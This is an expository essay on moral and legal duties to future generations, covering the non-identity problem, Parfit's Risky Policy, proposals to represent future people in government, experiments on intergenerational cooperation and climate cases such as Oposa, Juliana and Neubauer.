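A few philosophers accept the conclusion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* discusses two of them. David Heyd thinks it makes no sense to compare a life with never existing, so choices about whom to create are neither right nor wrong. David Boonin thinks such choices are not wrong as long as the resulting lives are worth living. He thinks we condemn them out of habit, because in ordinary cases, when someone is badly off, another person has often made them worse off. But many people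 who understand the difference between being badly off and being made worse off still think Kavka's couple act wrongly.

### Parfit's Risky Policy

Parfit's nuclear case appeared in 1983 and, with slightly different details, in his book the next year. A community must choose between two energy policies, both completely safe for at least three centuries. It chooses the Risky Policy, which gives people a somewhat higher standard of living over the next hundred years but involves burying nuclear waste where earthquakes may eventually happen. Many centuries later an earthquake releases radiation, and thousands of people get an incurable disease that has no symptoms until it kills them at about 40. Their lives are worth living, and none of them would have existed under the Safe Policy.

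Parfit more often used another case, Depletion, in which a community uses up its resources. Quality of life is slightly higher for three centuries, then much lower for a long time than it would have been with conservation. In one version, the later people still live much better than we do, so we can easily doubt that they have any complaint. If an invention replaced the lost resources, they wouldn't even seem to have one.

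The Risky Policy is more like a developer's choice because the benefits come early, the harm is only a risk when the community decides, and something people made eventually kills other people. Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, also finds the case apt because we naturally want to say the policy wrongs the people who live with the danger.

To consider whether the community could defend itself, Parfit compares it with a driver whose carelessness makes you lose a leg. A year later war breaks out, and the injury saves you from being conscripted and killed. The driver is still to blame because he couldn't have known this would happen. But a community that understands the non-identity problem knows before it chooses that the policy will not be worse for the people it kills. The community also doesn't override their wishes, since nobody can ask them, and if they are glad to be alive,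 they will not regret its choice.

Parfit nevertheless thought the objection to the policy was just as strong as if the same people would have lived either way. He supported this with a choice between two medical programmes. One would test pregnant women for a condition that handicaps the unborn child, and treat it. The other would test women before they conceive, and advise those with a different condition to wait two months until it passes. Each would result in 1,000 more children a year being born without the handicap, but there is money for only one. Cancelling the pregnancy tests would be worse for 1,000 particular children who could have been cured, while cancelling the other tests would be worse for nobody, because waiting would have produced different children. Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile, and more of the people he knew agreed than disagreed.

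He was so sure of this that he suggested it might be better to hide the problem from the people who decide on nuclear energy if nobody could find a convincing principle to explain the objection. He reasoned that their mistake would lead them to the right answer.

### Explaining the wrong without a victim

Parfit's own explanation compares outcomes without regard to who is in them. He proposed that when the same number of people would live either way, it is bad if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. The victims of the Risky Policy die at 40, and the people who would have existed in their place would have lived longer, so the policy has a bad effect.

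Large policies usually change the size of the population, and Parfit needed a wider principle to cover those cases. He called it Theory X, but he did not find it. One candidate is the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being. It implies that an enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller population with excellent lives, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ranking outcomes by average well-being avoids this, but it implies that having a very happy child makes the outcome worse if everyone else is happier still.

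An impersonal principle might also support the Risky Policy. If we simply add up gains and losses, a slightly higher standard of living for enough people will outweigh the deaths, as the customers' savings did in the case of the factory's neighbour. The result would be the same if the policy had no effect on who is born.

Kumar worries instead about how we would rank duties to posterity if they were owed to no one. We usually think that what we owe to particular people takes priority over other moral aims. Someone who says that climate policy must wait to protect jobs would then have a reason to put the living first, because duties to our contemporaries are owed to them. Kumar therefore wants an account on which the Risky Policy wrongs somebody.

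### Explaining it with one

Rights offer one such account, because an act can violate a person's rights without making them worse off. The philosopher James Woodward gave the example of an airline that refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and everyone on board dies. The refusal saved Smith's life but still violated his right to equal treatment. Similarly, the victims of the Risky Policy may have a right not to be killed by other people's waste, even though they owe their existence to the decision to bury it.

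Parfit replied that they might waive the right. He recalled a British politician who had welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. A middle-aged man whose mother was 14 when he was born wrote angrily to *The Times*, because the politician seemed to imply it would have been better if the letter writer had never lived. The man's early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive, and Parfit thought such a man would waive any right to a better start.

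This reply is weaker against the Risky Policy. A woman of 38 who is waiting for the disease to kill her can be glad she exists and still refuse to forgive the people who buried the waste. Parfit admitted he could not assume everyone would waive their rights. And if Darwall is right that only the person owed a duty can release us from it, we can't act on a waiver she has not yet given.

A larger problem is that rights explain only part of the objection. Parfit imagined two women, Jane and Ruth, who have inherited fatal diseases. Any child Jane has will die at about 40, as she will. Ruth's disease kills only males, and she could pay for a treatment that would guarantee her a daughter. She saves the money, takes the chance and has a son, who will die at 40. The two children have the same right to a full life, but Ruth seems to act much worse than Jane, because she could easily have had a child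 who would live longer. The community that chooses the Risky Policy is in Ruth's position. Parfit argued that we still have to compare the people who live with those who might have lived in order to explain what is worse about Ruth's choice.

Appealing to rights can also make too many choices count as wrong. If Kavka's couple violate their child's right not to be a slave, then an enslaved couple with no hope of escape seem to violate the same right by having a baby. Some philosophers avoid this by objecting to exploitation instead, since Kavka's couple profit unfairly from their child and the enslaved parents do not. The exploitation objection fits the Risky Policy well, because one group benefits by putting another in danger. It would not apply to a community that was careless but gained nothing.

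Another way to find a victim is to deny that harming someone means making them worse off. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin imagined a gold bar, dropped from the sky as a present, hitting you on the head. You are better off overall, but you have still been harmed. Elizabeth Harman proposed that an act harms a person if it causes them pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, whatever their life would otherwise have been like. By this standard, releasing radiation that kills people at 40 clearly harms them.

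Having a child also causes harm in this sense, since every child will suffer some pain. Harman answers that the harm counts decisively when another option would bring similar benefits without it, as the Safe Policy would. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, objects that a doctor who can save only one of two patients need not choose the one who would recover without pain, even though that choice would bring the same benefit without the harm. But both patients already exist and need the doctor, which is a reason to give each of them a chance. We have no such reason to choose the Risky Policy, because the people who would be born under it do not yet exist and do not need us to create them. A harder problem is that some people may fall below a normal quality of life without suffering anything on Harman's list. Those who want to count this as harm have to say where the normal level lies, and any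 particular level seems arbitrary.

Contractualists can argue that earlier people wrong later ones by failing to take due care. Kumar imagines that you are teaching your child to ride a bicycle when a driver speeds past. He misses you both, but he has wronged you by exposing you to serious danger for no good reason, even though he doesn't know who you are. On Kumar's account, the rules for such conduct depend on what anyone in a given position (a "standpoint") has reason to want, such as safety from injury. Whoever lives near the buried waste has a strong reason to reject a rule that lets earlier people risk her life for a slightly higher standard of living. If they take that risk, they wrong her, even if the earthquake never happens.

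Kumar argues that the policy put her at risk even though she would not have existed without it, because risk depends on the evidence available when people choose, and on general descriptions rather than identities. If a couple ignore medical advice to take a drug for six months before conceiving, they put their child at risk, even if the baby is healthy and later tests show that this particular child was never in danger.

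Kumar also does not count existence itself among the interests that define a standpoint, a point Elizabeth Finneron-Burns had discussed in "Contractualism and the Non-Identity Problem" (2016). If it counted, the community could tell each victim that it had given her a life in return for the danger. Kumar accepts that the victims cannot wholly regret the policy, but he thinks they may blame the people who adopted it for showing too little concern for anyone who might live there. Their blame would be somewhat less personal than usual.

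Wolf similarly argues in *Environmental Ethics, Future Generations and Environmental Law* that we owe it to anyone on the path below, whoever they are, not to roll a boulder down a mountain. This is true, but the case differs from a choice that decides who is born, because rolling the boulder does not determine who is on the path.

The drawback of the contractualist reply is that the complaint belongs to a position more than to a person. If we ask what is best for one particular victim of the Risky Policy, as Frick did for a single child facing vaccination, we cannot say that the Safe Policy would have been better for her. One possible answer is that, before the community chooses, any given person is about equally unlikely ever to exist under either policy, but if she does exist, she is more likely to die young under the risky one. But this answer reintroduces the minute claims of merely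 possible people.

Even so, the contractualist reply seems the most promising for risky technologies. Drivers, engineers and doctors already have to take care for people they cannot identify, and it would be odd if they could escape this duty by pointing out that their decisions also affect who is exposed to the risk. But the reply faces the difficulties of ex ante contractualism, because Kumar discounts each objection by the probability of the harm.

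### People the problem does not touch

Everyone alive today, including children, will exist whatever we decide, so a technology that may kill people within a few years can make them worse off in the ordinary sense. If a harmful technology is launched now and does its damage in twenty years, anyone over 21 by then can complain that the launch made things worse for them. Some younger victims can too, because a policy takes time to change who meets and when they have children.

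The non-identity problem also does not arise for people who would have been born whatever was done. Parfit contrasted the Risky Policy with a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later and kills thousands. He assumed that the same people would have been born if the technician had done his job, so the technician harms them. This assumption is questionable, because a technician who stays late at work may conceive a different child that night, and that child's life would affect who else is born. But if the assumption is false, the argument implies that hardly any act could harm anyone in the remote future, which seems a better reason to distrust the argument than to excuse the technician.

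Heyd points out that the same choice often affects both people who owe their existence to it and people who don't. If a woman buries broken glass in a wood before she conceives, her own child may owe its existence to the timing, but a neighbour's child who cuts a foot there does not. Officials who ignore an earthquake warning after the waste is buried also harm people who are already alive, even if those people owe their existence to the original policy. A developer can therefore still owe people, in the ordinary way, a duty to watch for danger and stay able to stop long after the launch.

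Carey (2022), in *Circumventing the Non-identity Problem*, argues that our duties to present generations require much the same outcomes as duties to future generations would, so we can avoid the problem without solving it. The argument is most convincing when a technology also threatens people alive today. It is less clear how much it helps with waste that will endanger nobody for three centuries.

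### When nobody comes afterwards

A technology might prevent later people from existing instead of leaving them badly off. Wolf retells an example that Toby Page invented in 1977, in which a project extracts extra energy from the sun and makes people far richer for about two hundred years. In 2180 the sun explodes and ends all life.

The people alive in 2180 would be in much the same position as the victims of the Risky Policy. If Kumar is right that the policy wrongs its victims, Page's project wrongs these people too. But nobody would live after them, so there would be no later people whose rights could be violated, who could die early or who could occupy one of Kumar's standpoints. Parfit's principle for equal populations does not apply either, though the total view would count the missing lives as a loss.

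Kumar considers a case in which a community adopts the Risky Policy but, as it turns out, no one later lives with the danger. He thinks the choice was wrong but wronged nobody. The community should have taken care because it had good reason to expect that people would live there. This does not mean that anyone was wronged by never coming to exist.

A complaint-based duty to prevent extinction must therefore rest on the objections of people alive when it happens. Finneron-Burns reached this conclusion in "What's Wrong with Human Extinction?" (2017). She argued from a contractualist view that causing extinction can be wrong because existing people would suffer and die early, or because they would be distressed to know that humanity is about to end. On this view, the loss of future lives is not the right kind of reason, since no one suffers that loss.

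Suppose a chemical painlessly made everyone infertile but killed no one directly. People who wanted children could complain, and so could the last generation, who would grow old with no one to nurse them or keep the power stations running. These complaints are serious, but they would be the same whether humanity would otherwise have lasted another century or another million years. Anyone who judged disasters by the number of complaints might also think it worse to kill half of humanity and leave the survivors' descendants sick for a thousand years than to kill everyone. Most people would find that ranking strange, which is some evidence that complaints are not all that matters.

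### Whether a better future can be a duty

Even if no future person could complain about our choices, the far future might still matter because it could be so good. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argued in 2019 that, in many decisions, the best option is the one with the best prospects for the far future. They also argued that when so much is at stake, we generally ought to do whatever is best. Mogensen agrees about which option is best but doubts that we have a duty to choose it.

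He first denies that large enough stakes always create one. For example, we may rescue Scanlon's trapped technician, and probably should, no matter how many viewers would miss the match.

In Mogensen's main example, a woman called Hiroko will have a blind child if she conceives now. If she waits a year, she will have a different child who can see. Mogensen assumes that blindness lowers well-being and agrees that it would be better to wait. But if Hiroko's only options were a blind child or no child, she would be permitted to have the blind child. She is also permitted to have no child rather than a sighted one. It would then be surprising if she were forbidden to have a blind child rather than a sighted one.

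This does not prove that Hiroko may go ahead, because permissions of this kind do not always combine. You may break a lunch date to save a stranger at great risk to your own life, and you may stay home playing video games rather than take that risk. But you may not break the lunch date to play video games. Mogensen argues that anyone who thinks Hiroko must wait has to explain why her case is like this one, and he finds no satisfactory explanation.

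The lunch example also illustrates Mogensen's positive view. The chance to save a life can *justify* breaking a promise without *requiring* you to risk your own life. He suggests that the goodness of a possible person's life is the same kind of reason. It can justify creating them, even if it makes others somewhat worse off, but it cannot oblige us to. He would pair this with a duty not to create lives full of suffering.

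On this view, replacing future people with happier ones is good but optional. Mogensen extends the point to the whole future by arguing that if Hiroko may choose the worse option once, she may presumably choose it any number of times. That step is doubtful, because although you may decline to give to charity on any particular day, declining every day of your life is much harder to defend.

He has another argument that does not depend on it. Our feeling that Hiroko should wait seems to come from the thought that a blind child would lack something normal. Few people think a woman must wait so that her child will have unusually sharp senses. Later generations will probably be richer and healthier than we are, so most attempts to improve their lives would be more like waiting to have a child with sharper senses.

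If Mogensen is right, the prospect of an even better far future does not oblige a developer to rush a technology out. But his argument concerns how good future people's lives will be, so it does not show that the developer may endanger them, and the objection to the Risky Policy is that it kills people. The good lives that would follow if humanity survived could justify large sacrifices to prevent extinction, but could not require them. Any duty to avoid the risk of extinction would need another basis, most obviously the people it would kill. In the invented case, that is still a strong reason to wait, because everyone whom a launch now would kill already exists.

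## A voice for future people in government, 1990s to 2026

Only people alive now can take part in decisions that affect future generations. A parliament debating a new reactor can hear from the builder, the neighbours and the customers, but not from anyone who will be born in 2150. Many democratic theorists think this is a problem even if the parliament decides well, because they accept the all-affected principle, that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Under this principle, future generations have a claim to a say in decisions that affect them, but they cannot exercise it.

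### Who has a claim to be heard

The political theorist Robert Goodin made the best-known case for the principle in a 2007 article, "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives". He started from the problem that a vote cannot settle who is entitled to vote, because we would have to know that before holding it. In practice, countries decide this by borders and history. Goodin thought the best justification for doing so was that people who live together usually have interests in common, so what some of them decide tends to affect the rest. But if shared interests justify the boundary, he argued, we should go by interests directly and include any outsiders whom our decisions affect.

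Goodin concluded that a coherent version of the principle must include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Suppose a country votes on whether to build a dangerous plant on its border. People across the border are affected only if the country approves the plant, so their right to vote would seem to depend on the result, which nobody knows when the list of voters is drawn up. Since a legislature can put almost anything on its agenda, Goodin argued, nearly everyone in the world should ideally have a vote on nearly everything. Short of that, he suggested, countries could limit what they decide or compensate the outsiders. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) added that even an ideal democracy, with no limit on who may vote, would need limits on what people may vote about.

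If distance in space does not remove a person's claim, it is hard to see why distance in time should. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, resists this by arguing that we cannot affect people who live several generations after us. Someone might say so because of the non-identity problem. But if buried waste kills a woman in the year 4000, it seems odd to deny that the people who buried it affected her, even if she would not have existed otherwise.

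The main rival view is that people have a claim to a say only in the laws they must obey, because the state can use force against them if they disobey. Thompson (2010), in *Representing Future Generations*, extends an idea of this kind to later citizens, who will have to live under many of our laws. One could object that they will be free to repeal those laws, and that if they don't, their own parliament is keeping the laws in force. Thompson answers that repeal may come too late, because the damage is often irreversible.

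He is right about the damage, but damage is an effect on people, and effects were not supposed to count under the rival view. A licence to build a reactor binds only the operator. It does not bind a woman who lives just across the border, or the people who will live near the waste in the year 4000, when the licence will have lapsed and the waste will still be dangerous. Anyone who thinks these people should have a say in the licence needs something like the all-affected principle.

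That principle leaves open how much of a say people should get. It can hardly be a veto, since nearly everyone in the world would have one under Goodin's version. If humanity lasts a few thousand more years, most of the people whom nuclear waste could affect have not been born, so with equal votes their proxies would always outvote the living. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss whether a vote should carry more weight when the decision affects the voter more. This would favour someone whose life is at risk over someone who would save a little on electricity. But we would have to agree on the size of the risk before we could weight the votes, and people usually disagree about how large it is.

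Giving future people a hearing is easier to defend. In *Constitutional Experiments*, Ekeli (2009) holds that people whose living conditions a decision seriously affects should have a chance to influence it, in person or through a representative, and that other considerations can sometimes override this claim. Under this principle, a parliament could still decide against future people, but it would first have to hear the case for them.

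### Speaking for people who cannot object

Somebody alive has to speak for future people, and this person would be an odd kind of representative because future people can't choose or dismiss her as voters can. Ekeli accepts that no reform will change this. Most of them will be born long after she has left office.

Nobody knows future people's opinions either, and knowing their basic needs doesn't settle many disputes. Ekeli imagines a majority and a minority that both claim to speak for future people. The majority wants more nuclear power to spare them a hotter climate, and the minority opposes it to spare them the risks.

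Hyams (2022) tries to fill the gap with hypothetical acceptance. Hyams borrows the political theorist Michael Saward's account, on which representing people means making a claim that they can accept or reject. Since future people can't do either yet, we have to ask whether they would accept a given representative. Hypothetical consent does little to justify a risk, but it may work better for choosing a spokesperson, because it at least rules out people whom nobody in 2150 would accept, such as the reactor company's lobbyist.

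Several theorists have proposed ways to bring such spokespeople into parliament. In 1996 the British political theorist Andrew Dobson suggested reserving some seats for representatives of the future and letting members of environmental organisations elect them. Ekeli objected that these members would have two votes while everyone else had one, and that other people may have different but equally sincere ideas about what posterity needs. In 2005 he proposed giving every citizen a second vote, which would fill perhaps 5 percent of the seats with members of parties founded to protect future generations. Thompson objects to this too, because the number of seats is arbitrary, the government would have to decide which parties really cared about the future, and voters could use their second vote to benefit themselves.

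Ekeli's 2009 proposal does without special representatives. It gives new powers to any third of the existing legislators, and works like this:

1. The minority presents a plausible case that a bill could seriously harm future generations.
2. It may then delay the bill until after the next election, or demand a referendum one to two years later.
3. Legislators who think the case is unfounded may take it to a constitutional court, where the burden of proof is on them.
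4. After the delay, a majority of the legislators or of the voters decides.

The people who use these powers answer to living voters, so nobody has to claim that future people elected them. Ekeli hopes that the threat of delay would also make majorities draft bills more carefully.

The danger is that an opposition party would use the rule to delay any bill it disliked. Ekeli replies that the party would need a plausible case and that voters would punish it for abusing the rule. This seems optimistic, because opposition parties often hold a third of the seats and almost any large bill has some long-term effect they could complain about. The rule also may not restrain technology developers, because it delays legislation and they often need no new law to go ahead. A minority friendly to a developer could even use the rule to delay a safety law, by arguing that regulation would deprive future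 generations of the technology's benefits.

### Trustees of the power to decide

Thompson, an American political theorist, thinks we should stop trying to make spokespeople for the future resemble ordinary representatives. He proposes that the living act as trustees of the democratic process, making sure that later people can still decide together what they want rather than trying to guess it for them. In the less demanding of his two versions, each generation leaves its successors at least as much control over their collective decisions as it has over its own. In the more demanding version, it leaves them as much control as it can without giving up any itself.

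Thompson's model is the tribunes of ancient Rome, who stood outside ordinary politics and could block laws to protect the common people. A modern equivalent could be a commission of experts or an assembly of randomly chosen citizens, such as the one that considered a new electoral system for British Columbia, Canada. Thompson thinks citizens would have more legitimacy than experts because they are more like the ordinary people of the future. These trustees could temporarily stop a government action that would seriously impair later people's ability to govern themselves, and an independent court would review their decision. They could also make governments justify such actions in a "posterity impact statement".

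This proposal requires much less knowledge of the future than the others. It also largely avoids the non-identity problem, because it protects a process that will exist for whoever is born. But it covers some dangerous technologies much better than others. It covers solar geoengineering well, because later governments could not safely stop it and would have lost a choice that we still have. But a waste store that gives cancer to a few hundred villagers would leave their democracy intact, so the trustees would have no grounds to intervene.

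Thompson's principle assumes that there will be later citizens, so it does not by itself rule out using a technology that would kill everyone. This is puzzling, because extinction would end collective decisions for good, which looks like the worst possible breach of trust. To rule it out, Thompson would need another premise, such as Hans Jonas's claim that humanity ought to continue.

Trustees for future generations should normally prefer a moratorium that each generation can renew or end, because a ban on a technology that later parliaments could not lift would take the decision away from them.

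### Two experiments on sharing with later groups

None of these reforms would achieve much if living people were unwilling to give up anything for future generations. Hauser, Rand and colleagues tested this willingness with a game in *Cooperating with the future* (2014). They recruited Americans online and put them in groups of five. The first group had a pool of 100 units, which were worth money, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. After each group there was an 80 percent chance that another would follow. A selfish player would always take 20, since later players could neither reward nor punish her.

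When members chose individually, 68 percent took no more than their fair share of 10 units. Even so, only 4 of the 18 pools that should have passed to a second group survived, and none lasted until a fourth. In another version, each member proposed an amount and everyone received the median proposal. All 20 pools survived for as long as that game went on.

Voting helps mostly because it stops a minority from overusing the pool. If three members want 10 units each and two want 20, free choice uses up 70 units and destroys the pool, while a vote gives everyone 10 and preserves it. People were also more willing to hold back when they voted, probably because no one else could then make their sacrifice pointless by taking more. FORRT's *Cooperating with the future*, a record of attempts to repeat the study, lists one successful replication, from 2018.

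Voting worked less well when players had to give up more to preserve the pool. It largely failed when it bound only three of the five members and the other two could take what they liked. In simulations based on the players' choices, 84 percent of pools lasted fifteen generations when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5 percent when it bound only three members. This result is the most relevant to technology, because a country that restrains its own developers is in much the same position as those three members if developers elsewhere carry on.

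Nobody in this game spoke for the later groups, and the vote succeeded because most players already cared about them. In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) tried something closer to proxy representation. Groups of three students at a Japanese university had ten minutes to choose between two options and divide the money. For the first group, Option A paid 3,600 yen and Option B paid 2,700. Choosing A cut both amounts by 900 yen for the next group, while choosing B left them unchanged. In some groups, one member had to negotiate on behalf of later groups, although she was paid from her own group's money like the others.

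Sixty percent of groups with such a negotiator (21 of 35) chose Option B, compared with 28 percent of groups without one (7 of 25). She also seems to have changed minds. Among the other members of her group, 54 percent ended up favouring B, compared with 28 percent of people in groups without a negotiator. Her effect was clearest in groups where at least one member cared little about other people's gains, according to a questionnaire afterwards. Among these groups, 13 of the 21 with a negotiator chose B, and none of the 9 without one did.

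The evidence is weaker than the total of sixty groups suggests, because the groups formed twelve chains and each group could see on a whiteboard what the earlier ones in its chain had chosen. Among the groups that went first, five of the seven with a negotiator chose B, compared with one of the five without. Kamijo and colleagues also warn that Japanese students may have tried to do what their professors seemed to expect.

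Later studies have had mixed results. In *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (2026), Kuo, Wu and colleagues asked half of the people in a Taiwanese survey to imagine themselves as a future generation, which made them 11 percent more likely to choose a carbon tax. But the paper also reports that the technique had little effect on city dwellers in Bangladesh and, in another study, no effect on donations to environmental groups. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* (2025) found that people chose more sustainably when later members of their own group would benefit, and more selfishly when outsiders would. In one of its two studies, the groups were Japan and China. Thompson points out that we cannot tell which present country the citizens of a distant future state will descend from, so voters who care mainly about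 their own nation's descendants may do little for remote generations.

Laboratory games also leave out much of what makes restraint difficult. The players knew exactly how each choice would affect the next group, whereas people arguing about a new technology disagree about whether it is dangerous at all. Players in the American game could earn at most a dollar on top of their fee, while a developer may stand to lose billions. The Japanese students could see the next players in the waiting room. Supporters of a new technology usually say it will make later generations better off, but in neither game could taking more now benefit later players.

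### Four national institutions

Some countries have created offices to look after the interests of future generations. These offices differ mainly in whether they can delay a decision or only comment on it.

| Institution | Strongest power over a decision | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations, 2001 | Demand time to examine a bill | Ended in 2006 after one term |
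| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations, 2008 | Call for a halt to environmentally damaging activities and go to court | Became a deputy to the general ombudsman in 2012 |
| Finland's Committee for the Future, 1993 | Report to parliament and examine the government's long-term plans | Permanent since 2000 |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner, under an Act of 2015 | Make recommendations that public bodies must follow or publicly explain why not | Still operating |

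Israel's commission came closest to what the theorists had in mind. Its head, the former judge Shlomo Shoham, could demand information from government agencies and join parliamentary committee debates. World Future Council (2016), published by a foundation that campaigns for future generations, reproduces the commission's own description of its work, which lists science among its fields and mentions a power to initiate bills. FDSD's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) calls delay perhaps the commission's most significant power. Asking for more time can kill a bill near the end of a parliamentary session. That may be why the World Future Council, according to NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations*, thinks the commission had an informal veto. Some members of parliament resented the commission's interference and others its cost, and parliament did not appoint a second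 commissioner.

The Hungarian ombudsman lost his independent office when a government with a two-thirds majority rewrote the constitution. The Finnish committee and the Welsh commissioner have survived, and neither can stop anything on its own. Four cases are too few to show that parliaments tolerate only weak guardians, but they fit Thompson's expectation that trustees of the future would more often have too little power than too much. They also suggest a weakness in his plan, since the trustees would depend on the goodwill of the politicians they were supposed to restrain.

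None of the four is known to have delayed a transformative technology. The Welsh system's best-known success came in 2019, when the government cancelled a planned motorway near Newport that the commissioner, Sophie Howe, had opposed. The first minister cited the road's cost and environmental impact, so it is hard to say how much her opposition contributed. Finland's committee can inform parliament's decisions but has no power to postpone them. In 2002, nine years after creating the committee, parliament approved a new nuclear reactor by 107 votes to 92.

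This record is partly due to the fact that these offices mostly oversee governments, while private companies develop many of these technologies. The Welsh Act, for example, places duties on public bodies, and the Welsh government does not license nuclear reactors. Campaigners who want a binding order against a government or company have gone to court instead.

### The United Nations and the European Union

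Malta proposed a guardian for future generations at the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio. According to United Nations University, governments left the idea out of the final document and rejected another version in 2012. When the idea came up again in 2024 negotiations, some governments had trouble seeing how future generations differ from young people, and others wondered whether anyone could represent people who do not exist.

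In September 2024 governments adopted a non-binding Declaration on Future Generations. In it they took note of the Secretary-General's plan to appoint a special envoy, who would advocate long-term thinking but have no power over governments. *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026) reports that a UN official expected the appointment within weeks. In June 2025, however, the budget committee declined to pay for the post. The United Nations now describes the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of its finances and continuing reforms. It has also been setting up a staff network to encourage long-term planning across its agencies.

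The European Commission moved faster, adopting its first Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness on 4 March 2026. In it, the Commission promises to make more use of forecasting and impact assessments when it drafts policy. Tilbury praises the strategy for naming a responsible commissioner, Glenn Micallef. But much of it is about people who are already alive. It includes a check on how major proposals affect the young, along with measures on housing, jobs and healthcare. These may be good policies, but a teenager who cannot afford a flat, unlike people not yet born, can complain to a politician and can either vote already or will soon be able to. The Commission plans to report on its progress in early 2028, the year the UN General Assembly is due to review the Declaration.

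## Courts and the claims of future generations, 1993 to 2026

A commissioner for future generations can usually only advise, whereas a judge can order a government or a company to stop. But a person needs legal standing to sue, and the usual rules for standing are suited to living people who have already suffered some harm.

American federal courts use a test with three parts, which appears in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a ruling on a suit about AI safety:

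- The plaintiff has suffered a concrete and personal injury, or will suffer one soon. A possible future injury is not enough, because the threat must be "certainly impending".
- The injury is fairly traceable to what the defendant did.
- A court order would probably remedy it.

The test is meant to stop people from using the courts to pursue political disagreements in which they have no personal stake. Courts in other countries are often less strict, but many still require plaintiffs to show that the matter affects them personally.

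A woman who will be born near a nuclear waste store in the year 4000 fails this test. Her injury is about two thousand years away, and nobody can say who she is, so nobody can show that the danger affects her in particular. The company that buried the waste could blame the leak on eighty generations of caretakers. It could also raise the non-identity problem. A court could order a better container today but could not be sure that later governments would maintain it.

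Courts appoint guardians for infants, but a guardian normally acts for a particular child. Some lawyers who want to protect later generations have therefore asked judges to relax the rules, but most have looked for living people whose own injuries would justify the same court order.

### The Philippine children

The best-known attempt to relax the rules is Oposa v. Factoran. In 1990 a group of Filipino children, acting through their parents, sued the environment secretary, Fulgencio Factoran, to make him cancel all timber licences and issue no more. They argued mainly that the scale of logging violated the right to "a balanced and healthful ecology" in the Philippine constitution. A trial judge dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court revived it in July 1993. It held that the children could sue on behalf of themselves, others of their generation and later generations, because each generation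 has a responsibility to preserve nature for the next.

Lawyers disagree about whether the court's remarks on later generations affected its decision. The Philippine legal scholar Dante Gatmaytan argued in "The Illusion of Intergenerational Equity" (2003) that they did not, because losing the forests would also injure the living children, who could have sued on their own behalf alone. If so, the remark about the unborn was obiter dictum, a comment that was unnecessary to the decision and does not bind later courts. The Supreme Court did not itself cancel any licences, but sent the case back for trial and allowed the children to add the logging companies as defendants.

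The remark carries more force now than it did in 1993. In 2010 the Supreme Court adopted procedural rules that let any Filipino citizen bring an environmental case on behalf of others, including generations yet unborn. Marvic Leonen, a judge on the court, later argued for abandoning or narrowing the idea of suing for the unborn. He warned that someone who brings such a suit and loses might prevent anyone else from making the claim again. The unborn also can't tell the court that they disagree with the person speaking for them, whereas in a parliament rival spokespeople might voice that disagreement. These are good reasons to be careful about who sues and how far a defeat should bind others, but weaker reasons to allow no such suits, because that would deny the unborn any hearing.

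### Climate cases brought by the living

In Juliana v. United States, 21 young Americans sued their government in 2015 for promoting fossil fuels despite knowing the danger. The climate scientist James Hansen joined the case as guardian of future generations. The plaintiffs asked the court to order the government to plan a phase-out of fossil fuel emissions.

A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2020 by two votes to one. The majority accepted that some of the young people had real injuries. One had left her home because water was scarce, and another had repeatedly fled floods. It also accepted, at that stage, that government policy might have contributed to these injuries. The plaintiffs failed on the third part of the test because the majority thought designing and supervising the plan they sought was work for politicians. The court therefore did not need to decide whether Hansen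 could represent people who do not exist. The case ended in March 2025, when the US Supreme Court declined to hear it.

Young people were more successful in Germany. In Neubauer v. Germany, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in March 2021 that a 2019 climate law was partly unconstitutional. The law required Germany to cut its emissions by 55 percent from their 1990 level by 2030 but set no detailed targets after that. The court reasoned that Germany would use up most of its remaining carbon budget by 2030, and that the cuts needed afterwards could be so steep that they would restrict almost everything people do. The law therefore already threatened the future freedom of people who were alive in 2021. The court ordered parliament to set targets for the years after 2030, and parliament also raised the 2030 target to 65 percent, which the court had not required.

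The judgment was only partly a victory for future generations, though it is often described as one. The judges stated that unborn people do not hold fundamental rights under the German constitution. The constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations, but this duty gives no individual a right to sue. In Darwall's terms, the state can fail in the duty without wronging anyone who could complain.

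KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of more than 2,000 Swiss women whose average age was 73, brought the next major case. They argued that heatwaves were especially dangerous to them and that Switzerland was doing too little to cut emissions. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated their right to respect for private and family life, which it interpreted as including protection from serious effects of climate change. The court left Switzerland to choose the remedy.

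Four of the women had also sued as individuals, but the court found that none was affected severely enough to qualify as a victim. It let the association sue because climate change concerns everyone and because the people who will bear much of the burden later have little influence on decisions today. Concern for future generations was therefore part of the court's reason for hearing the association, although the rights it defended belonged to living people.

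In Held v. Montana, sixteen young people challenged a state law that prevented officials from considering greenhouse gases when they reviewed projects such as coal mines. Montana's constitution requires the state to maintain a clean and healthful environment "for present and future generations". In December 2024, the state supreme court upheld the young people's victory by six votes to one. It held that their own injuries, including the effects of wildfire smoke on their health, gave them standing even though other Montanans suffered in similar ways. The remedy was much easier to grant than in Juliana because the court only had to strike down the restriction on what officials could consider, not close a mine or write an energy plan.

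The International Court of Justice took up the question at the request of the UN General Assembly, after a campaign started by law students from Pacific island countries. Nobody had to prove an injury, because the court was giving an advisory opinion rather than deciding a lawsuit. In July 2025 it advised unanimously that states have legal duties to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, and that a state that breaches them may have to end the breach and make reparation. It used fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting those duties. It did not declare that unborn people could bring claims of their own, and its opinion is not binding.

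### The Maastricht Principles

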